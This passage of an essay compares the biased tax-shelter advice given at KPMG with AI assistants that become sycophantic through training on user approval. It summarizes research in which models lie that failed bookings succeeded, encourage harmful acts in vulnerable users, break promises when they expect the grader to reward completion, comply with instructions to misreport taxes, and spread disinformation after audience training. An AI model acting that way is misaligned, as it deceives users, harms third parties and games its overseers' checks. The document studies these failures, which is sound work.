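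Later results were less consistent. Cloyd, Spilker and Wood (2012), in *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals' Information Search Behaviors*, gave 83 experienced professionals a research task and varied both the client's preferred position and the supervisor's initial belief, which made four groups of about 20 people each. The results generally matched the researchers' predictions in a case where the client had made a loss, but not in one where the client had made a gain. Across the experiment, people whose searches were more biased thought the evidence for the client's position was stronger, and those who thought so recommended it more strongly. One would expect this pattern if biased research leads to biased advice, but a correlation can't show that the search came first in anyone's reasoning.

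Supervisors can catch some of the bias in tax research memos. In *The Influence of Biased Tax Research Memoranda on Supervisors' Initial Judgments*, Barrick, Cloyd and Spilker (2004) tested supervisors with a position too weak to defend on its merits. The supervisors found an unbiased memo that reached the correct conclusion more persuasive than a biased one.

Another experiment closely matched the conditions at KPMG. *The effect of source credibility on tax professional judgment in consulting engagements* had seniors and managers from the five largest accounting firms review memos while a research database logged the order and length of each search. The memos came from either the firm's national tax office or local staff, and either the client or the firm had started the work. The reviewers checked most thoroughly when the memo came from the national office and the firm had started the work,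 as with BLIPS. Apparently, professionals can become more suspicious, even of headquarters, when their own firm has something to sell, at least if nobody like Lanning is waiting for their answer.

Vermeer, Spilker and Curatola, in *The Effects of Economic and Social Bonds with Clients*, found that professionals recommended aggressive positions most strongly to clients of moderate economic importance, and less strongly to those of low or high importance. The bias therefore does not simply grow with the fee. Professionals who identified closely with a client also gave more aggressive advice, except when the client was one of the most important. Advisors may take more care to protect a very large client from a mistake. Bobek, Hageman and Hatfield (2010) report in *The Role Of Client Advocacy In The Development Of Tax Professionals' Advice* that earlier studies had mixed results on whether seeing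 oneself as the client's advocate changes tax decisions.

The experiments make it credible that an honest tax professional will sometimes overestimate how strongly the law supports a client's position. They don't show that this happens every time, and a short exercise with no fee, colleagues or deadline is very different from three months of argument inside a firm.

### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

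Advisors also push taxpayers to obey the law. *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance* (Klepper, Mazur and Nagin, 1991) presents a model in which a paid preparer can reduce the penalty a taxpayer faces on an item if the law on that item is ambiguous, but not if it is clear. Hiring a preparer should therefore improve compliance with clear rules and worsen it with ambiguous ones.

Evidence from IRS audits also supports this. One analysis compared paid preparers' returns with self-prepared returns line by line, using the number of official rulings on a subject to estimate how ambiguous each line was. It found that preparers enforced the clear requirements and helped their clients take advantage of the ambiguous ones. But the IRS decides what counts as noncompliance in this data, so some of what it counted on ambiguous lines may have been correct readings of the law.

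The overall effect on tax revenue is uncertain. Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025) write that there is little evidence on it. They are trying to measure it by following clients who switch preparers, using every individual US tax return from 2011 to 2020.

An ordinary preparer works with the ambiguity already in a client's affairs, but the designers of BLIPS created ambiguity with the loan premium. A shelter firm can therefore make a simple transaction hard to understand by using the same skill that helps a preparer with a confusing return.

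### Competition among inspectors

Clients can also take their business elsewhere, which puts pressure on the firm as a whole. This pressure is hard to measure in tax opinions because so few reach a judge. Vehicle inspections offer much better data. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The driver wants to pass, and the garage hopes to keep a customer whose service and repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. If a polluting car passes, the public breathes the exhaust.

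Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28,001,355 vehicle tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, raised the pass rate, but by less than the one before. When facing competition, new garages were more lenient than established ones, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

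To check whether high pass rates just meant that cars in busy areas were cleaner, the researchers compared cars that were tested in different ways. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can cheat by making temporary adjustments or secretly testing another car. From 2004, newer cars had a computerized test that was harder to manipulate. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, a pattern that cheating explains better than cleaner cars do.

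The evidence from New York garages is stronger evidence about competition than anything available for tax shelters, but it concerns deliberate cheating rather than moral seduction, since a mechanic who tests one car in place of another knows what he is doing. The comparison with accounting firms is also imperfect because New York fixed the price of a test. Garages couldn't compete by charging less, so leniency was one of the few things they had to offer, whereas KPMG could set its own fees. Still, a wealthy client turned down by KPMG could ask Ernst & Young, and partners at both firms knew it.

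### Firms or individuals

*Confidence Games* (Rostain and Regan, 2014), a history of the shelter industry, emphasizes the conditions in which the professionals worked. Political attacks had weakened the IRS, competition for clients had increased, and tax practitioners had relaxed their norms against aggressive advice. New financial instruments made abusive shelters harder to detect. *Snake Hall*, Legal Business' review of the book, adds that law firms habitually measured themselves by profit per partner.

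*Taxes and death* (Regan, 2010) examines the fall of Jenkens & Gilchrist, a law firm that closed in 2007 because of its shelter work. Regan looks beyond competition in general to the particular market a firm competes in and who has influence inside the firm. At KPMG, the leaders responsible for the tax practice's revenue could press the reviewers for an answer, but the reviewers had no comparable power over them.

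Prosecutors alleged deliberate fraud, a simpler explanation than unconscious bias. In 2005 KPMG acknowledged responsibility for what *The KPMG Tax Shelter Prosecutions* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005) describes as a massive tax fraud conspiracy, with at least $11 billion in fraudulent losses and $2.5 billion in evaded tax. According to the IRS, the firm and its partners were charged with inventing "false and fraudulent factual scenarios" to support the shelters. The Department of Justice also accused some of them of withholding documents and giving false testimony during the IRS and Senate investigations. If true, those accusations are hard to explain as unconscious bias, because people who hide documents usually know why the documents would hurt them.

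The admission is weaker evidence than it looks because KPMG made it as part of an agreement to avoid prosecution, which gave the firm a strong reason to accept the government's account. It is also weak evidence about any particular person. The government charged Watson along with the people who had overridden him. *The KPMG Tax Shelter Case and the Right Against Self-Incrimination* (Urgenson and Hernandez, 2008) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees, so no jury decided what they had believed. A jury did convict others, including Raymond Ruble of Brown & Wood. The tax lawyer Keneally accepted that some of the alleged conduct would be criminal if proven, but thought the line between a permissible shelter and an abusive one might be harder to see than the government suggested.

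The system can be at fault even if some of the people in it were dishonest. Rostain and Regan themselves wrote that the firms "perpetrated fraud not only on the government but also on their own clients." The BLIPS emails show more awareness of the problem than moral seduction predicts, but also more open disagreement than would be likely in a conspiracy. Watson and Rosenthal objected even though they worked for the same firm as Wiesner and Stein, so individual character did affect what people wrote. Their objections didn't stop the sale, because Watson eventually agreed and the firm had a way to proceed without resolving his doubts.

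## How training on user approval shapes an assistant's advice

The KPMG reviewers who doubted BLIPS gave in after weeks of pressure from colleagues who wanted the product approved. If an AI assistant tends to give pleasing answers, the tendency comes largely from training rather than from pressure by colleagues. During training, thousands of comparisons between answers gradually change what the model produces. Two formulas describe this procedure, and neither includes a term for people outside the conversation.

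### From a rater's choice to a reward

Developers call the model that learns to predict raters' choices the reward model. It gives each answer a score r, and for two answers, A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula usually links the scores to the choice:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the rater has a 73% chance of picking it, and a 2-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If raters pick a pleasing answer over a candid one 60% of the time, the pleasing answer ends up scoring about 0.4 points higher.

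This formula has no term for a tenant who will receive a landlord's letter. She can affect the scores only if the rater thinks about her and picks the fairer letter, and some instructions make that less likely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) notes that crowdworkers for one public dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were told to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A rater who follows that instruction judges the letter as the landlord would. Even a rater who ignores it sees only the text and never learns what happened to the tenant.

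The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to," and β sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Features that raise r become more common in the answers, even if the developer never meant to reward them.

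### When the pleasing answer wins

Suppose a freelance designer asks whether she can deduct the whole cost of a two-week holiday in Italy because she met a client there once. A candid answer tells her that most of the cost is personal. A pleasing answer tells her that the meeting made it a business trip. The developer scores both with a simple formula, where w is the weight on user approval:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

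| | Candid answer | Pleasing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score if w = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Score if w = 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Score if w = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The pleasing answer wins when 0.6 + 0.3w is greater than 0.9 − 0.4w, which happens once w exceeds about 0.43.

The scores in this example don't include harm to others, so they are the same whether the deduction costs the Treasury $500 or $5 million. If the developer subtracted 0.1 from the pleasing answer's score for the lost revenue, that answer would win only if w exceeded about 0.57, but someone would have to decide to include this penalty and estimate its size. Quality here measures only how sound the advice is, though graders could also count harm to outsiders if they were instructed to.

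A small lead can have a large effect. At w = 0.5 the pleasing answer leads by 0.05. Suppose the original model gives that answer 30% of the time. By the second formula, training with β = 20 raises this to about 54%, and β = 60 raises it to about 90%. But if the original model gives the pleasing answer only 1% of the time, β = 20 raises it to less than 3%. Shapira and colleagues also conclude from their general result that a model already confident of the right answer changes little. Training on approval is therefore more likely to shift advice on unsettled questions than on clear ones.

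### How much raters reward agreement

The example assumes that people approve more of the pleasing answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence that they sometimes do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset on 23 features, then measured how well each feature predicted which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

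They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, since the bare corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the error, the false answer usually scored lower, though on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging someone else's mistake.

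Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, but some decreased when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same training can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions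 and more honest on others.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta refined the question by checking whether the user was right. Agreeing with a correct claim is good advice, so a dataset full of correct claims will favor agreement for that reason alone. In three collections of human choices, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one.

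| | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate, which is evidence against the idea that raters simply like flattery. On Chatbot Arena, however, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement was strongest when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

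Shapira and colleagues had conjectured, without testing it, that ratings would be more biased when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. A rater who shares the user's misconception tends to mistake agreement for accuracy, and a user who rates the answer always shares it. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for it to be confirmed. The person who asks also judges the answer when a user clicks a thumbs-up button or a client decides whether to pay for a tax opinion.

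Even a consistent preference among raters doesn't determine what the reward model will learn, because the formula gives more weight to lopsided choices. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer nine of them to the correction by 60 to 40, but reject the tenth by 99 to 1. The agreeing answers win most of the comparisons but get a slightly lower average score than the correction. A few raters who strongly penalize bad advice can therefore affect what the model learns, provided they recognize it.

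### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the model's reward signals went wrong, though it is the company's account of its own conduct.

OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model uses memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

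Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone. OpenAI's written rules for the model already prohibited sycophancy, but the company had no test for it in its launch process.

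The company launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, even though the testers had a doubt about it. Like the KPMG reviewers' doubt, theirs was hard to quantify, while figures supported the case for going ahead.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | All users have it |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
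| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI said the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples from users. In one, a user wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

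The A/B test was a poor check because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. A model that had got better at winning approval would do well on it. Brown & Wood's second opinions on KPMG's shelters had a similar flaw, because the two firms had drafted their letters together.

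OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it has not published the weights. Georgetown Law asks who approved the launch. It also reports that an OpenAI model designer blamed unintended effects of the standing instructions that the update launched with, so the new signal was probably one cause among several.

Flattery made the problem easy to notice, but harmful agreement can occur without it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues found that praising users and agreeing with their errors correspond to different patterns of activity inside several open models. By strengthening or weakening one pattern, they could change one behavior with little effect on the other. A developer who removes the flattery may therefore still have an assistant that tells the designer to deduct her holiday.

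### Training on simulated users

OpenAI reversed its mistake before anyone could see what further training would do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took this kind of training further in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with ordinary safety training, and trained it over repeated rounds of conversation. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies, and each round made highly rated behavior more common.

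In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight or similar service, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence and rewarded encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage them, including in acts that would hurt other people.

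Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. To see why, suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of good advice. An assistant that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, while one that gives each group what it approves of gets 100%. Training on approval pushes toward the second, however small the vulnerable group, as long as the conversation contains some clue about who belongs to it.

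In the main experiment, the descriptions of vulnerable users gave strong clues that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the descriptions didn't reveal this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed the problem because they average over many ordinary conversations. Devoting up to 75% of the training data to conventional safety examples did little to reduce it. Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant, instead of lying about bookings, began steering people away from making them.

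When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning. It resembles the moral seduction that Moore and colleagues described in auditors, who come to see each convenient conclusion as justified. The resemblance may be superficial, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached an answer.

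The researchers simulated the users and built the weakness into them, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many ChatGPT users reward bad advice. It does show that small models, at least, can learn to find such users through approval training without anyone intending it.

### One signal among many

Developers can fairly object that nobody trains a current assistant on approval alone. OpenAI already listed several other signals in 2025, and computers can check answers in mathematics and programming. If approval had a weight of only 0.1, the candid answer in the deduction example would win by 0.86 to 0.63. The variation between models also suggests that the problem is controllable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to invite unwarranted agreement, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

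Other training signals counteract the pull of user approval only to the extent that they score the better answer above the more pleasing one. If the law is unsettled, or the grader doesn't know it well, both answers might get 0.8 for quality. The more pleasing answer then wins if approval has any weight above zero. Paid tax preparers behave similarly, enforcing the clear rules and exploiting the ambiguous ones.

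When the scores are close, a small change in the weights can also reverse which answer scores higher. At w = 0.40 the candid answer leads by 0.02, but at w = 0.45 the pleasing answer leads by 0.015. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a broadly similar failure, in which a new signal and other changes weakened a safeguard that was still in place.

The other signals may have the same bias. Replacing human raters with AI graders doesn't guarantee neutrality, because bias can enter through the written guidelines the graders follow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values like supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasized or suppressed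 each of 20 values. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasized a value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Among values chosen at random, emphasizing some increased unwarranted agreement and emphasizing others reduced it.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy comes from having several objectives, because politeness and rapport sometimes conflict with correcting the user. They call an answer sycophantic if it shifts toward a cue from the user at the expense of accuracy or sound reasoning. An accurate letter that helps a landlord frighten a tenant out of a valid claim might not count as sycophantic under this definition. More signals for accuracy would improve the designer's tax advice, but they wouldn't protect the tenant unless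 one of them measured what happened to her.

### What a model learns about its grader

As automated graders do more of the scoring, a model may learn to satisfy them rather than its users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect by observation because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

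The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents describing what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which those preferences were swapped. Any difference in behavior between the copies would show whose wishes influenced the model more.

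They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
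|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it predicted would score well. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. When the grader and users preferred different programming styles, later versions also followed the grader's preference more often.

The study measured reward-seeking in programming tasks, so it provides little direct evidence about user approval. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds that the trend comes from a single training run and that training on the fake documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the finding matters for advice. If an assistant behaves well because it expects a grader to check for honesty, its behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it will advise a user when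 it expects no check or expects the user to be the grader.

### A fee and a reward signal

When KPMG's partners approved BLIPS, they knew that every sale would bring in a fee. An AI assistant receives no reward when it answers a user's question, because the reward signal only adjusts the model during training. A thumbs-up changes later answers only if the developer uses it in further training. Users therefore have no direct equivalent of offering an advisor more money for a favorable opinion or threatening to take their business elsewhere.

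A tax partner can turn down a client for fear of a fine, a ruined reputation or prison, but a model has no career or liberty to lose. The o3 results show that a model's beliefs about scoring can affect what it does, but they don't show that it would respond to a law. Legal penalties therefore have to work through the developer, who can change the training.

The developer also has a kind of control that no accounting firm had, because it chooses which training signals to use and how much each one counts. KPMG could choose its products and its bonuses, but it couldn't decide what its clients would pay for or rewrite what its partners cared about. The developer has its own reasons to favor approval, since users who enjoy the product are more likely to keep paying for it. In this respect, the comparison between the developer and the leaders of KPMG's tax practice is closer than the one between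 the model and a reviewer like Mark Watson, who could at least object.

A client whom KPMG misled could consult a stricter lawyer, but a user who asks the same assistant again in a new conversation gets the same model with the same flaw. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If 2% of them rewarded bad advice in the way Williams and colleagues simulated, that would be 10 million people.

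Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Two users with opposite views could each get agreement from the same model, and neither would have an obvious reason to suspect that the same flaw affected both answers.

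Copying also makes repairs faster. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, whereas the IRS spent years tracing BLIPS buyers and contesting their returns one by one. But restoring an earlier model doesn't undo what people did on the faulty model's advice, such as filing a tax return or sending a letter to a tenant.

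## Experiments on whether pleasing the user harms others

Tests of sycophancy rarely measure how much an assistant's advice harms people outside the conversation. Most check whether a model repeats a user's factual error or praises weak work, and involve nobody except the user. Since 2025, a few experiments have come closer to measuring that harm, and in one of them a charity lost real money.

### Advice about quarrels

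People often ask AI assistants about conflicts with partners, relatives and friends, so the advice affects someone who isn't in the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisors approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The study's chart shows differences from the human figure, so this probably means 48 percentage points, or a rate of about 87%. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every post selected, but the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. The third set contained 6,560 statements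 about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, and the models approved of 47%. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do, is roughly the average of these three results.

These rates leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, except on the Reddit posts, where the models had to give a verdict. The typical model took a clear position on only about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so a rate of 87% can mean explicit approval in about a quarter of all its answers. In the October 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues also counted the unclear answers in other ways and found that models still approved more often than humans.

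Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such answers affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's conduct as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

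| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after approval | Willingness to repair, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined questions about apologizing, making things better and changing one's behavior. The 10% drop in the live chat amounts to half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. The approving replies were also less likely to address the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

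Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many took its approval for a fair judgment and called it "objective" or "honest." According to the preprint, participants mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the critical version, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart by how fair they seemed.

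Stanford University's account of the study (2026) suggests that the style of the answers hid the bias, because models rarely said outright that the user was right. One test question came from a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model answered that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship." A tax opinion can also give clients the conclusion they want in neutral professional language.

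### Compared with a neutral assistant

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so some of the difference may be due to criticism making people more apologetic. They left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a later paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng, describes in a footnote an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one.

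The two results can both be right. Suppose people's willingness to apologize is 5 out of 7 after criticism and 4.5 after either approval or a neutral reply. An experiment like Cheng's would find a drop of half a point, while a comparison with a neutral assistant would find no difference. Then the other person would be less likely to get an apology because the assistant failed to criticize the user, and removing the flattery would not help. But the two studies also asked different questions, since someone can refuse to apologize without placing more blame on the other side.

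Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with the sycophantic assistant became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best. The participants' friends and relatives didn't take part, so the study didn't measure whether they noticed any change.

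### Dishonest tax reports

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) directly measured a loss to a third party. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, they ran 13 experiments in which people could earn more if another person or an AI lied for them.

The simplest experiments used a die. Participants earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, over ten rolls. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it.

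| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, gave very similar results. People who turned the dial toward profit never had to state a lie, which seems to have made cheating easier. KPMG's clients had a similar advantage, since they could name the tax loss they wanted and leave the rest to the firm.

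In the tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. They then had to declare their income, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. They wrote instructions in ordinary language telling a human agent and an AI model how to file the declaration. On average, they wanted the human to declare 85.0% of their income and the model 82.9%. On $100 of earnings, that difference would cost the Red Cross about 70 cents.

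Human and AI agents differed much more in how they responded to instructions than in the instructions they received. Across the tax and die tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60% of them in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The human agents resisted more successfully than KPMG's reviewers did, perhaps because the agents received one instruction from a stranger and had no boss like John Lanning.

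The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had a limited effect on most models. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited the specific kind of misreporting and came at the end of the user's message. To write such warnings, a developer would have to foresee each kind of misconduct, which would be very hard for tax advice because new schemes keep appearing.

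This is good evidence that an obliging model can cost an outsider money. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the models were following orders, whereas a sycophantic advisor gives the answer the user wants without being told to. The researchers also didn't compare models with different amounts of approval training. They found that the newer models responded less to warnings than GPT-4 did and suggested that stronger training to please users might be the reason, but they didn't test this. All four models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current assistants behave.

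### Training to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did change the training. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people, who picked the message they preferred from each pair. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or news stories for training and another 1,024 for testing.

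GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. These are the rates before training and after training with text feedback:

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Product misrepresented | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Election disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
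| Social media disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the toll in the news story was at least 78.

The changes look more dramatic as percentages because the starting numbers were small. In their summary, El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which means that about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained some, up from about 17. That is a substantial change, but the number of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from about 9 to 13.

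The summary also wrongly pairs some figures from different training methods or models. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained by the first method and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. With the first method alone, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, so a 6.3% gain means the trained model won about 56% of the time.

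Like the simulated audience, real people tended to prefer the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

In the sales task, the pitch misled the same people who chose it. They resemble the clients who bought an unsound tax opinion more than the taxpayers who covered the lost revenue. False election claims and casualty figures could also harm people outside the audience, but El and Zou measured the messages' content rather than what readers believed or did afterward.

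### When models push their own opinions

Making assistants defer less to their users could cause a different problem, described in *Advising or Convincing?* by Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026). They first forced each of six models to pick a side on 220 questions without correct answers, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned toward one side or the other asked for help thinking the question through.

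Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score favors the side the advising model had picked. If A is the score when the user agrees with that side and B is the score when the user disagrees, then:

influence of the model's own side = (A + B) / 2

influence of the user's side = (A − B) / 2

A model that always follows the user scores +4 and −4, so its own side has no influence and the user's side has an influence of 4. A model that always argues for its own side scores +4 both times, so its own side has an influence of 4 and the user's side has none.

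On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly sided with the user. Grok 4.6 argued for its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six could argue either side convincingly on request, so the researchers attribute the differences to training.

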